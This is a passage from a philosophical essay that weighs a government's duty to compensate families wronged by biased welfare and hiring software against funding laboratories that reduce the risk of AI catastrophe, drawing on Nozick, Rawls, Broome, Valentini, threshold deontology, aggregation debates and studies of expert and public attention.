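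This explains why a government may not keep faulty fraud software running to spend the savings on AI safety, but it is less clear what it implies about delaying compensation. In one chapter Nozick treats a right as a claim that others either leave you alone or fully make up for your loss. On that view, the government might fund the laboratory now and pay the families in two years, with enough extra to cover the harm done by waiting. But elsewhere in the book he holds that others need your consent before they use what is yours, and the families haven't agreed to let the government use the money it owes them.

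Critics of AI bias would also have trouble accepting the rest of Nozick's theory. The rights he recognizes are against interference, and owners may generally do as they like with their property. A landlord who rejects a tenant because of ethnicity, or an employer whose software rejects applicants for that reason, would probably violate none of these rights. Nozick's ideal state doesn't tax people to pay for the police, so it would be unlikely to have a budget for AI. Anyone who wants to use side constraints against AI bias therefore needs a different account of which rights people have.

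In a footnote, Nozick also raises the possibility that people may violate side constraints to avoid "catastrophic moral horror". Barrett takes this as an admission that rights can be overridden if the stakes are high enough. *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State* (2026) likewise argues that Nozick implicitly treats natural rights as restricted, not absolute. His view fits the threshold reading if it includes this exception.

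A few philosophers accept the absolute reading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) reports that Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish". Emet, in *Agent-Relative Restrictions and Agent-Relative Value*, points out that an absolute ban on intentionally killing the innocent would forbid killing one innocent person even if that were the only way to prevent the annihilation of all sentient life in the universe. Emet finds this implausible, and an equally absolute duty to pay a debt on time would be even less plausible.

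### Goodin on form and strength

People who think justice comes first often point out that duties of justice are perfect, that somebody in particular can demand that you perform them, and that they correspond to rights. The political philosopher Robert Goodin replies, in a 2017 article that Barrett quotes, that a duty's form doesn't determine its strength. A perfect duty might always give you a weak reason to act, while an imperfect duty might give you a very strong reason, but only on some occasions.

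Suppose you have promised to meet someone at noon, and on the way you pass a drowning child. You should save the child and be late. Since some people think the child has a right to rescue, Barrett adds a case that avoids this complication. On your way to the appointment, an eccentric billionaire offers to give a million dollars to effective charities if you stop and chat. If you hurry on, nobody whom the charities would have helped can complain that you wronged them, but if you stop, the person who is waiting can complain that you broke a promise. Even so, you should stop. You can answer the complaint by explaining that something more important was at stake. (If you aren't convinced, make the donation larger or the appointment more trivial.)

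This is a good argument against the absolute reading, but a broken appointment is a small wrong, and Rawls had larger ones in mind. Barrett replies that even when we say people have a right to something, we specify whom a breach would wrong, not how serious it would be. For example, people may have a right to a fair share of resources, yet making the shares slightly less fair could be worth it for an enormous gain in welfare. That is true, but the families' complaint is more serious than a slightly unfair share. The welfare office accused them of fraud and took their income, and a duty to put that right can be weighty as well as owed to particular people.

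On one common view, when a more important duty overrides another, you still have to apologise or make up for not doing what the overridden duty required. So even if the government were justified in funding the laboratory first, it would still owe the families their money.

### Barrett's case against a usual priority

Barrett also rejects the weaker view that justice, though it lacks absolute priority, nearly always outweighs beneficence in practice. Barrett argues that philosophers underestimate how much good institutions can do, not that they overestimate justice. Barrett cites an estimate that it costs about $4,500 to save the life of someone in extreme poverty. For the $10 million that the American government will spend to save one American, it could save more than 2,000 people abroad. David Miller, another political philosopher, thinks that emergencies which justify forcing people to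 do more than justice requires are rare, but on Barrett's figures, a rich government faces something like an emergency every time it draws up a budget.

The same problem arises in Barrett's example of a government that could either pay reparations to people with inherited claims or do vastly more good for others. Suppose, to use invented figures, that $90 million would either give 9,000 claimants $10,000 each or save 20,000 lives abroad. Barrett leaves the choice open, but rejects the reply that the money already belongs to the claimants, so the government can't do anything beneficent with it. That reply gives justice priority by definition, but we could still ask whether the government should use the claimants' money to save 20,000 people.

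Paying the wrongly accused families is easier to defend than paying the heirs. The welfare office wronged the families themselves, and recently, so nobody has to work out what they would have inherited if history had gone differently. The rival project is also less certain to save lives. Malaria charities, the alternative to paying the heirs, save lives every year, whereas the laboratory has only a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction. Someone could agree with Barrett about reparations and still put the families first.

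Barrett's argument removes the presumption in favour of justice without creating one in favour of beneficence, so we have to compare the particular claims. Those who give justice priority have reasons to think such comparisons will go badly.

### Protecting people from being traded off

The Dutch scheme would pay Nadia, the mother discussed earlier, €30,000. Ignoring exchange rates, that money could save six or seven lives abroad at $4,500 each. Hardly anyone thinks the tax authority may therefore keep it, even if it promises to give all of it to a good charity. Part of the point of having a right to the money is that she doesn't have to show that nobody else could use it better.

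Suppose that paying Nadia does a tenth as much good as saving a life, which is probably an overestimate. If the authority still has to pay her, then *w*, the weight of justice, must be more than 60. A weight of 40 was enough to put the 20,000 families ahead of the laboratory, so anyone who thinks the authority must pay Nadia, despite what a charity could do with the money, has good reason to think the government should pay the families first.

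Barrett could reply, with some justification, that we are too used to ignoring deaths in poor countries, and that our confidence about Nadia reflects this habit. We also give her claim weight partly because honouring debts is useful. If offices could cancel a debt whenever they found a better use for the money, they would have less reason to avoid wronging people, and nobody could rely on them. Someone who cared only about beneficence would count these bad consequences too. But they don't seem to be the whole reason for paying her, since the authority would owe her the money even if nobody else would ever find out.

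But defenders shouldn't rely too heavily on the separateness of persons. If losses to different people could never be added together, five deaths would be no worse than one, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on deontology notes that few philosophers who believe in deontological constraints accept that conclusion. Defenders need the more modest claim that a right can prevail even when the combined losses to other people are large.

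### High stakes as an excuse for any injustice

Loi and colleagues, writing for AlgorithmWatch, worried that the prospect of endless future generations could outweigh human rights. Officials can cite human extinction as a reason again and again. One year they could postpone the families' compensation to pay for a laboratory. The next year they could keep the biased software running because it saves 20 million euros, which could pay for more tests. Later they could imprison a few researchers without trial. If the stakes are high enough to justify postponing the compensation, they may seem high enough to justify the rest.

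The best protection against abuse of the exception is to allow it only when the injustice is necessary. In the standard example, terrorists have hidden a nuclear device, and torturing an innocent person is the only way to save a thousand others. A government that wants another 50 million euros can usually borrow it, raise taxes or cut something else, so it rarely needs to commit an injustice to get the money. This protection is imperfect because the officials who want to use the exception are often the ones who decide whether they have an alternative. But it is a better response to the danger of abuse than an absolute rule, which would forbid them to act even in a real emergency.

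### Tiny chances of vast benefits

If we count the hundred trillion people who might live in future, a project that lowered the chance of extinction by one in ten billion would add 10,000 expected lives. That is 50 times the value of compensating the families. Barrett and Schmidt report estimates of up to 10<sup>45</sup> future people if we include digital minds, and on that estimate lowering the chance by one in 10<sup>40</sup> would be worth 100,000 lives. Nobody could check whether a project had so small an effect, and somebody could claim it for almost any project. However much weight we gave to justice, a large enough estimate of the number of future people could outweigh it.

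People who believe in strict duties have a similar problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes the worry that tiny chances of breaking an extremely weighty moral constraint could dominate our decisions, just as tiny chances of an astronomically good outcome could. A government could always hire one more auditor, who would have perhaps a one-in-a-billion chance of finding another wrongly accused family. If justice had such absolute priority that even this chance came before every benefit, the government would never spend anything on famine relief.

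Reversing the order and giving absolute priority to avoiding catastrophe also does not help. Stefánsson argues that attempts to model precaution in this way must either allow cyclical choices, lead to paralysis, or give extreme importance to the smallest possible difference in value.

The obvious response is to ignore very small chances. Smith notes that we do this all the time in everyday life, but that it is controversial as a way of managing risk and has no place in expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, examines several problems with this policy, including its dependence on how we divide up the possibilities. Suppose we ignore any chance below one in a million. A laboratory that lowers the risk of catastrophe by two in a million has an effect large enough to count. But if we list its effects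 on pathogens, cyberattacks and loss of control separately, each may fall below the threshold, and we would then ignore them all.

This problem is a good reason to distrust arguments that depend on 10<sup>45</sup> people, but it doesn't refute the case for AI safety. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is not tiny, although the difference that one laboratory makes is. Even a small chance of disaster can be the most important consideration in a decision, as Broome (2013) says of climate change in *A small chance of disaster*, but we first need to judge morally how bad the disaster would be.

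### Whether preventing a catastrophe reaches the threshold

If there is an exception for disasters, human extinction ought to come under it. But what the exception permits depends on whether we measure the disaster itself or what the government can do about it. Eight billion deaths would exceed any threshold, so if only size mattered, the government could set aside its debt to the families to print a leaflet about AI safety that might have a minute chance of helping.

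It makes more sense to count the deaths a measure would avert in expectation. With the threshold at a million, the 8,000 expected deaths the laboratory would avert are too few by a factor of 125. To reach the threshold, it would have to lower the chance of extinction by at least one in 8,000. Counting expected deaths also fits the stock example better, because torturing the innocent person is supposed to save the thousand people for certain, whereas the laboratory will almost certainly make no difference to whether humanity survives.

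A programme that lowered the chance by one in a thousand would avert 8 million expected deaths and pass easily. On the reading that gives justice extra weight, that weight would have to exceed 40,000 for the families still to come first.

If future people count, the result depends heavily on how long humanity will last. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, the laboratory makes 100 million expected lives possible and passes the threshold. If humanity will last only another thousand years, the figure is about 100,000, and the laboratory fails. Some philosophers also deny that it is good to create more happy people at all. It would be odd if a family's right to be paid this year depended on such questions. The exception for moral horrors is also easier to defend for disasters that people suffer than for lives that never begin.

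Hurd's *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018) describes the philosopher Larry Alexander's worry that thresholds are arbitrary additions made to rescue a theory from counterexamples. It is hard to say why the right number is a million and not 900,000. Thresholds also produce strange results in cases that fall just short of them. If the number of people in danger is one below the threshold, it may be permissible to pull another person into danger and then kill an innocent person to save everybody. Similarly, a government whose safety programme fell just short of the threshold could let a company release a slightly more dangerous model, and then use the greater danger as a reason not to pay its debts.

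The result can also depend on how we group the projects. Suppose 125 laboratories would each lower the chance of extinction by one in a million, and their effects add up. None of them would reach the threshold alone, but together they would avert a million expected deaths. A defender of the families could reply that the injustices add up too. If each laboratory used money that the government owed to 20,000 families, 2.5 million families would go unpaid, and only a larger disaster should justify that.

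This reply replaces the fixed threshold with one that rises with the seriousness of the injustice. But if the threshold is always, say, 50 times *J*, the rule is to meet the duty of justice unless *B* is at least 50 times *J*, which is the extra-weight rule with *w* set at 50. The article on deontology, citing the economist Amartya Sen, similarly notes that a sliding threshold may lead to the same choices as a theory that looks only at consequences but gives extra weight to what the agent does.

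Of the government's duties to the families, the duty to stop using the software should weigh most, because the government would otherwise go on wronging people itself. Compensation matters a great deal too, but the government can still pay it later, with something extra for the delay, if a much more effective safety programme can't wait. The government could hardly use that programme as a reason to keep the software running, since switching it off would take little or no money from the programme.

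## Who owes each duty, and where the two compete

The opening example suits the argument for putting AI bias first, because the government's own welfare office wronged the families, while other people create the risk of catastrophe. Most of us would agree that you should right your own wrongs before you do good elsewhere. But suppose Marta, a retired teacher, has €1,000 to give away. She has never built an AI system or used one on anybody. She could give the money to a legal centre that represents the families, or to a laboratory that tests powerful AI systems. Somebody else owes the families compensation, so Marta needs another reason to put them first.

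### Four duties

In *Basic Rights* (1980), the philosopher Henry Shue argued that every basic right creates three duties: to avoid depriving people of what they have a right to, to protect them from others who would deprive them of it, and to aid them if they lose it anyway. A right not to be assaulted, for example, requires people not to assault one another. It also requires police and courts to deter assault, and help for victims when deterrence fails. Shue wanted to show that a right to food isn't fundamentally different from a right to physical security, since both require some people to hold back and others to act. Human rights lawyers now divide duties in a similar way. According to *Legal Duties*, from the Center for Economic and Social Rights, most scholars and activists accept that every human right comes with duties to respect, protect and fulfil it.

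Shue's list needs an addition for AI bias, because a welfare office that has wronged a family owes it more than a bystander does. That makes four duties:

- not to do an injustice
- to repair an injustice you have done
- to stop injustice by others
- to aid people in need, whatever the cause

Everyone has a duty not to commit injustice, and those who do commit it have a duty to repair it. Both are duties of justice on almost any account. Aid is normally a matter of beneficence, although Gilabert would count some urgent help as justice. Philosophers can disagree about the duty to stop other people's injustice. Shue derives it from the victim's right, which makes it look like a duty of justice. But on an account like Valentini's, people who protect a stranger from a danger they didn't cause are giving assistance, unless they have a special responsibility, as the police do.

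### Broome on private and public duties

Climate change raises a similar question about who owes what. Broome (2012), in *The Public and Private Morality of Climate Change*, considers an average person in a rich country. On a very rough estimate, her emissions each year shorten other people's lives by a day or two in total. She could offset them all for a few hundred dollars, for instance by funding cooking stoves that burn less firewood. The same money, given to a charity that treats tuberculosis, could add years or even decades to somebody's life. So if her only duty were to do as much good as possible, she should go on emitting and support the charity.

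Broome thinks people must offset their greenhouse gas emissions because emitting is an injustice. In Broome's view, emitters knowingly do serious harm to others, mostly for their own benefit, don't compensate the people they harm, and could easily avoid harming them. *Climate Matters Pro Tanto, Does It Matter All-Things-Considered?* reports that Broome's book *Climate Matters* (2012) gives this duty priority, with few exceptions, even over doing more good in some other way.

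Governments control far more resources than individuals do. After a large government had paid for tuberculosis treatment, malaria control and clean water, it could still do further good by cutting emissions. Its duty to do good, which Broome calls the duty of goodness, therefore requires all of these. Broome concludes that individuals have only duties of justice over climate change in their private lives, while governments have duties of both justice and goodness.

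Under this division, an AI developer that wrongs people by exposing them to a risk can't justify doing so by giving its profits to a tuberculosis charity. If Broome is right, the government has a duty of justice to pay the families and also a duty of beneficence to fund worthwhile protection against catastrophe, such as the laboratory. A large government may well be able to afford both.

The two harms also differ in whether offsetting could prevent them. Broome says that if you remove a tonne of carbon dioxide for every tonne you emit, you do no harm through the climate, rather than harming people and then compensating them. A developer could try the same defence if its safety research removed as much risk as its models added, though it would face the same doubts as Anthropic's claim to make the whole industry safer. An employer whose software rejects applicants because of their race can't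 use this defence. If it pays to make another company's software fairer, other applicants benefit, but the people it rejected have still lost their interviews.

### What each agent owes

The table applies the four duties to a developer, a deployer, a government and a donor like Marta.

| Agent | AI bias | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the most powerful models | Not to do an injustice; to repair its share of one | Not to do an injustice, if exposing the public to the risk wrongs them |
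| Deployer, such as a welfare office or an employer | Not to do an injustice; to repair one it has done | Usually only to aid |
| Government | To stop injustice by others; also to repair, if its own offices did the wrong | To stop injustice by others; also not to do one, if it builds dangerous systems itself |
| Donor with no part in either harm | To aid, and perhaps to help stop injustice by others | To aid, and perhaps to help stop injustice by others |

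A company that builds the most powerful models may owe duties of justice over both bias and catastrophic risk. Its models may be biased when employers use them to sort job applicants, and if the charge against developers is right, the company also wrongs the public by risking a catastrophe. Both duties require it to refrain from something, and it can meet both at once, so neither is a reason to put off the other. The company can make amends for bias afterward but not for extinction, so it can meet its duty over extinction only beforehand.

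Not every developer is in this position. Workday doesn't build models that could plausibly cause a catastrophe, so it could owe a duty of justice over bias but no greater duty than anyone else over extinction. The same goes for most deployers, but one that put a powerful AI system in charge of an electricity grid, for example, would itself be imposing a serious risk.

Bias has no special priority for Marta, because nobody has a claim against her. The families' claim is against the government, and the public's claim, if it has one, is against the developers. She would be helping in either case, so she should presumably ask where €1,000 would do more good. Much of the public argument about priorities is addressed to people in her position, such as foundations choosing grants and researchers choosing topics. Telling them that justice comes before beneficence doesn't help them choose, because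 they aren't responsible for what the government owes the families or for the risk the developers create.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report a Delphi study of 24 kinds of AI risk. In late 2025, 272 experts answered the same questions over three rounds and saw one another's anonymous reasoning between rounds. They broadly agreed that, for nearly every risk, the most responsibility lies with developers of general-purpose models and with governments, regulators and standards bodies. They judged users and the public the most vulnerable but gave them much less responsibility.

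However, the study defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, ability to deal with the risk, and causal influence. A government that did not help cause a danger could score highly because it can regulate it. The ratings therefore indicate who ought to act, but not whether their duty is one of justice or beneficence.

### A duty to help others get justice

A defender of the argument can reply that Marta does have a duty of justice to the families. Rawls thought that everyone has a natural duty of justice, which binds people whether or not they have agreed to it. It requires us to do our share in just institutions that exist and apply to us, and to "assist in the establishment of just arrangements when ..." (quoted in Mandle and Reidy, 2014, *Natural duty of justice*). If Marta's country lets welfare offices and employers use biased software unchecked, its institutions are partly unjust,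 and she has a duty to help reform them. She would then have a reason of justice to support the legal centre, even though she wronged nobody.

Valentini, in *The Natural Duty of Justice in Non-Ideal Circumstances*, argues that the natural duty of justice requires much less than people suppose. In one example, a university treats its students slightly unjustly because its contracts don't let staff cover for absent colleagues. Seventy per cent of the staff campaign for better contracts, and the rest do nothing. The students can complain about the university and the inactive 30%, but they can't demand that the campaigners do extra work to make up for the injustice. If the campaigners do it anyway, the students should be grateful. Students could demand this work only at a university where covering for colleagues was already part of the job.

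Valentini thinks citizens are in the same position, unless their country has a strong tradition of expecting them to make up for one another's shortfalls. Suppose reforming the use of AI would cost €50 million in a country of 10 million adults, and an equal share of €5 each is fair. If 30% refuse to pay, the others would have to pay about €7.14 each. Marta owes €5 as a matter of justice, and paying the other €2.14 would be beneficence. She would still have more than €990 of her €1,000 that the natural duty of justice does not require her to give.

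The duty can even disappear. If reform needs many supporters and Marta can be almost certain that hardly anyone else will help, Valentini thinks justice doesn't require her to waste her money. So the more people neglect an injustice, the less justice requires of those who care about it. Valentini calls this implication unpalatable and softens it in several ways. Mere doubt about whether others will help doesn't release Marta, and she should normally signal that she is willing to do her part. People who helped to cause the injustice may have to campaign even when success is hopeless, to express their regret. And because Marta has kept money she would otherwise have owed as a matter of justice, she can owe more as a matter of beneficence.

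Valentini argues that even when lives or livelihoods are at stake, the victims aren't necessarily entitled to more than everybody's fair share, because high stakes can make a duty weightier without entitling anybody to demand it. This fits Goodin's point that a duty's form doesn't determine its strength. Valentini accepts that duties of justice are more stringent than duties of beneficence, but only when the stakes are the same, which they aren't in Marta's choice.

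Even a more demanding natural duty wouldn't clearly favour the families. To be just, institutions must presumably protect people from being killed as well as from discrimination. If Marta's country lets companies expose everyone to an intolerable risk, she has a natural duty to help change that too. But many countries already have laws and courts that deal with discrimination, whereas institutions to control dangerous AI mostly don't exist yet. Rawls limited the duty to build new institutions to cases where it doesn't burden us too much, so Marta might owe slightly more to existing institutions.

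### The right to life and the right to equal treatment

Governments have a clearer duty than Marta to stop injustice by others. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already requires governments to regulate AI because of the risk of extinction. They start from the right to life in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty. This right forbids states to take life arbitrarily, but it doesn't currently bind private companies directly. Under the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies should respect human rights but aren't legally obliged to.

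States, however, must also protect people's lives against threats from others, including companies. The European Court of Human Rights has held that this duty extends to foreseeable natural disasters. States are also responsible for dangers that start in their territory and harm people abroad. The countries where the leading AI developers work would therefore have a duty to everyone, while a country with no such companies could do little beyond cooperating with others.

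The main difficulty is that nobody knows how likely an AI catastrophe is. In *Osman v. United Kingdom*, a 1998 case about police protection, the European Court asked whether the authorities knew or ought to have known of "a real and immediate risk" to a particular person's life. The risk of an AI catastrophe would probably fail that test. Druzin and colleagues rely instead on General Comment 36, the United Nations Human Rights Committee's interpretation of the right to life. The Comment extends the duty to protect life to reasonably foreseeable threats and adds that a state can violate the right "even if such threats and situations do not result in loss of life". In effect, the Committee accepts that a state can wrong people just by leaving them exposed to a risk.

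Druzin and colleagues combine this with the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible harm. They infer that states must keep assessing AI's risks and set up a legal framework for licensing and supervising its development. States would have some freedom in how they did this.

The argument is plausible, but it takes the law further than courts have gone. General Comment 36 explicitly endorses precaution for environmental threats, and Druzin and colleagues extend it to AI by analogy. They also cite *Daniel Billy v. Australia*, in which islanders complained that rising seas could make their homes uninhabitable in 10 to 15 years. The Committee considered this distant threat but found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to act. A government could make the same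 argument about AI, though it would have to believe it had as much time.

Article 26 of the same treaty protects people against AI bias by requiring the law to prohibit discrimination and guarantee effective protection against it. In ordinary times, neither this right nor the right to life ranks above the other. Even in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, states may not suspend the right to life, and their emergency measures may not discriminate solely on grounds such as race, sex or religion.

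In practice, equality law is much more developed. Mobley could sue Workday under existing American statutes, which define discrimination and set out what the victim can recover. Someone who objects to a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe has no comparable law, and Druzin and colleagues can only suggest bringing test cases before human rights tribunals, as climate campaigners have done. The duty to prevent a catastrophe is therefore harder to enforce, but this reflects what legislatures have done so far. If people have a right to be protected from such a catastrophe, the lack of a statute may be part of the injustice.

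### Whether talk of extinction reduces concern about bias

Premise 4 of the argument is that the two duties compete for the same resources, which can mean public attention, lawmakers' time or money. Evidence about attention doesn't settle whether the duties compete for lawmakers' time or money, since people could worry equally about both problems while a ministry had enough money for only one.

The best evidence on attention is Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 British. One group read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI threatening human existence. Other groups read about immediate harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines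 in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the answers. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, or how much they would matter.

The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But concern about immediate harms didn't consistently fall. In the first experiment, readers of the extinction headlines rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harm than the control group did. Concern fell only in the second experiment, where they rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the many hypotheses tested, this fall just missed the usual standard of statistical significance, and the third and largest experiment didn't reproduce it. In all groups, people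 thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

These results count against the idea that people who hear about extinction stop caring about bias. They are weaker evidence about the effect of months of news coverage, since the participants read only a few headlines. Participants could also rate both dangers as serious, while an editor with limited space on a front page has to choose between them. In a press release from the University of Zurich, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

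Warnings about extinction may not hold the public's attention for long. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argued that such warnings hadn't produced lasting mobilisation, and that concern about AI rose more when messages dealt with jobs, relationships and mental health. They wrote before Coxon's widely read resignation post, so extinction may now be a more effective message than it was.

Specialists do seem to rank bias below several other AI risks. The experts in the Delphi study rated each risk's severity from 1 to 5. Dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks all scored 3.49, and the concentration of power and false information scored slightly lower. Each expert could also name three top concerns, and the five named most often were weapons and cyberattacks, the concentration of power, disinformation, dangerous capabilities, and the loss of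 a shared sense of reality. Discrimination was not in the top five on either measure.

This doesn't show that the experts would fund the laboratory before the families. Saeri and colleagues asked how much harm each risk might do, not whether anyone would be wronged, and a small harm can be a serious injustice. The lists also don't divide neatly into present and future problems, since false information and the concentration of power are already causing harm. And the study set its threshold for a catastrophe far below extinction, at a million deaths or a loss of 100 billion dollars. By that definition, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. They gave every risk at least a 5% chance even if governments and companies took cost-effective precautions.

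### Lawmakers' time

Politicians may respond to talk of extinction differently from the public, as Kayser-Bril (2026) argues for AlgorithmWatch in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. In December 1953, American cigarette companies met in New York and decided to answer evidence about smoking by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril thinks AI companies have found a better strategy, which is to talk about enormous future dangers so that present ones look small and only the companies seem able to control their products.

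Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. In March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Musk and others signed a call for a pause, which none of the executives among them observed. That September, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the warning about extinction and praised voluntary rules that AI companies had drawn up in the United States. A few months later, according to Kayser-Bril, she was pushing to weaken much of the act. Kayser-Bril doesn't claim to know of a secret plan and thinks the executives probably just noticed that the message worked.

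The industry plausibly benefited, but the order of events doesn't show that talk of extinction was the cause. European governments also wanted to protect their own AI companies, which gave them a reason to weaken the act even if nobody had mentioned extinction. Swoboda and colleagues raise the same doubt about investment. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in 2023, but the simplest explanation is that ChatGPT attracted investors and alarmed people at the same time.

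The act suggests that legislators can deal with both problems in one law. It requires checks for biased data in high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, and assessments of the systemic risks of the most powerful general-purpose models. The Union has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems. This delay supports the complaint that protection against bias has weakened, but not any particular explanation of why. Lawmakers can run out of time, but a parliament that has already called experts, drafted definitions and set up a regulator for one AI problem may need less time for the next.

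### Money

The laboratory and the families clearly compete for money within a single fixed budget, but it is less clear whether they compete across all donors. In August 2023, three months after the statement on extinction, the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Its previous grant to the League, in 2021, was $570,000 over five years. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. The foundations might have given more if nobody had talked about extinction, but there was no obvious collapse in funding.

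The two tasks also don't always need the same people. In the Netherlands, the state struggled to assess claims fast enough, and lack of money wasn't the main obstacle to repair. People who can judge whether a family lost its house because of the benefits affair can rarely test whether a model could help design a pathogen. Competition is more likely among AI researchers, who could study either problem. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes continuing struggles between specialists in AI ethics and AI safety over funding and public attention.

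If developers create the danger, they should pay for the tests that show how dangerous their systems are, and the two duties would then compete less for public money. The government could charge them a licence fee, fund the laboratory from it, and leave the 50 million euros for the families. America's medicines regulator already gets almost half its budget from company fees. Such fees can make a regulator too friendly to the industry that pays them, so the government would have to set the amount and control how the laboratory spent it. A fee also takes time to introduce, so if the danger were urgent, the government might have to pay for the first year or two itself. It can't pass on the cost of repair in the same way, because its own office wronged the families.

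### Measures that serve both aims

Some measures reduce both dangers. Saeri and colleagues note that a single AI model can help people carry out cyberattacks, spread disinformation and develop weapons, so a precaution built into the model may reduce several risks at once. In hiring experiments, Karvonen and Marks found internal patterns linked to race and sex, and by altering these they cut the differences between groups to under 2.5% in every case. The models' written reasoning hadn't revealed the bias, and it might not reveal a dangerous ability or aim either, so safety researchers also need to look inside models.

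Outside access could help in the same way, because an evaluator who can examine a model before its release can test it for both racial bias in hiring and the ability to design pathogens. A law that makes companies report serious incidents could cover wrongful rejections as well as near-disasters. Protection for whistleblowers might help people like Sandra Palmen, whose warning the Dutch tax authority set aside, as well as engineers who think a laboratory is taking reckless risks.

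Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found signs of this common ground when they compared 1,770 papers on AI ethics with 1,780 on AI safety. The ethics papers dealt more with injustice and existing harms, and the safety papers more with dangers from future capabilities, but both raised concerns about a lack of transparency, results that others can't reproduce, and weak governance. The comparison used titles and abstracts, so it shows shared concerns but doesn't establish that the same measure would satisfy both fields. For example, a company could publish tests of whether its model can help make weapons without disclosing how the model treats job applicants.

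A measure against catastrophe can cause injustice. Jones (2023), in *Beyond 'Error and Terror'*, gives examples from climate policy. Governments have built hydroelectric reservoirs that forced marginalised communities from their homes, and have encouraged the use of crops for fuel, which raised food prices for the poor. Jones argues that policies can deliver justice as well as reduce risk, but only if their designers set out to do both. For example, the closure of coal mines can come with a programme to protect the miners' livelihoods.

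AI safety could easily go wrong in a similar way. Suppose a government uses software to flag suspicious orders of laboratory equipment, in order to prevent an engineered pandemic. If the software flags scientists with foreign names more often than others who place the same orders, it wrongs them much as the welfare software wronged immigrant families. The government should test the software for bias before using it, and give any scientist it flags a quick way to appeal to a person who can release the order.

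## How to choose between two claims of justice

A government can sometimes use a licence fee or a measure that serves both aims to avoid choosing between reducing AI bias and reducing catastrophic risk, but sometimes neither is available. Suppose a government can afford only one of two projects. The first would stop a benefits system that is otherwise certain to wrongly cut off the income of 10,000 people next year. The second would lower by one in 100,000 the chance that an AI catastrophe kills all 8 billion people alive. Suppose also that the 10,000 have a right to their income and that everyone has a right to protection from the catastrophe. Both claims are then claims of justice, so the rule that justice comes before beneficence can't settle the choice, and the government has to compare the claims themselves.

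The safety project would avert 80,000 deaths in expectation, but would lower each person's chance of dying by only 0.001 percentage points. Comparing this with a lost income requires a common measure, however crude. Suppose each of the 10,000 would suffer a loss worth $20,000, including debts and distress. At the American government's figure of about $10 million per life saved, that loss is one five-hundredth as bad as a death, and lowering a person's chance of dying by 0.001 percentage points is worth $100. These figures leave out whatever makes being wronged worse than having bad luck.

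### Adding up expected harm

The simplest method is to multiply each harm by its probability and add up the results. Stopping the benefits system prevents losses of $200 million. Averting 80,000 expected deaths is worth $800 billion, 4,000 times as much, so the government should fund the safety project.

In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) add up expected welfare in this way but include future people, which makes the total far larger. They point out that a 50% chance of no future people only halves the expected number, while a 1% chance of a very large future can multiply it by 100. But people who never exist probably have no claim of justice, so this comparison covers only people alive now.

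Even when it leaves out future people, the method gives some results that are hard to accept. It would favour the safety project if the project cut the risk by only one in 300 million. The government would then leave 10,000 people without an income to give everyone on Earth a benefit worth about three cents.

Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, illustrates the objection with a driverless train heading for an unconscious man. A bystander can stop the train, but this will make every passenger late. If the harm of lateness adds up across passengers, the bystander ought to let the train kill the man when enough passengers are on board, which hardly anyone believes.

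Someone who favors adding up claims across people can reply that preventing 80,000 expected deaths is different from sparing many people a small inconvenience, because each person gains a better chance of staying alive. The disagreement is then about whether billions of tiny chances of death should count like deaths or like minor inconveniences such as arriving late.

### The dispute over adding up claims

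In the 1970s John Taurek argued that the number of people who could be saved shouldn't count at all. Moreno (2022), in *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?*, explains the argument with six people who need a drug. David needs the whole supply to survive, and the other five need only a fifth each. Saving the five is better for each of them and worse for David, but Taurek asks for whom it is better that five people live instead of one, since nobody suffers five deaths. Weyma Lübbe, who also rejects adding up harms to different people, would toss a coin because that gives all six the highest equal chance of survival. Moreno defends this view but grants that it seems very counterintuitive to deny that 10,000 fatal car accidents are worse than one.

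Scanlon's contractualism, which Finneron-Burns applied to extinction, used to come close to Taurek's position because Scanlon compared objections one pair at a time. In his best-known example, helping a technician who is in great pain in a television transmitter room would interrupt a football match. Each viewer's objection to the interruption is weaker than the technician's objection to the pain, so the number of viewers doesn't matter.

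Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, now calls this ban on adding up a mistake. Contractualism is meant to justify principles by taking everyone's reasons into account, and comparing only the strongest reason on each side ignores most of the people involved. Suppose the tide is rising around one stranger on a rock and five on another, and a boat can reach only one rock. The single stranger's reason to want rescue counterbalances that of one of the five, but nothing counterbalances the reasons of the other four, so the boat must go to the five.

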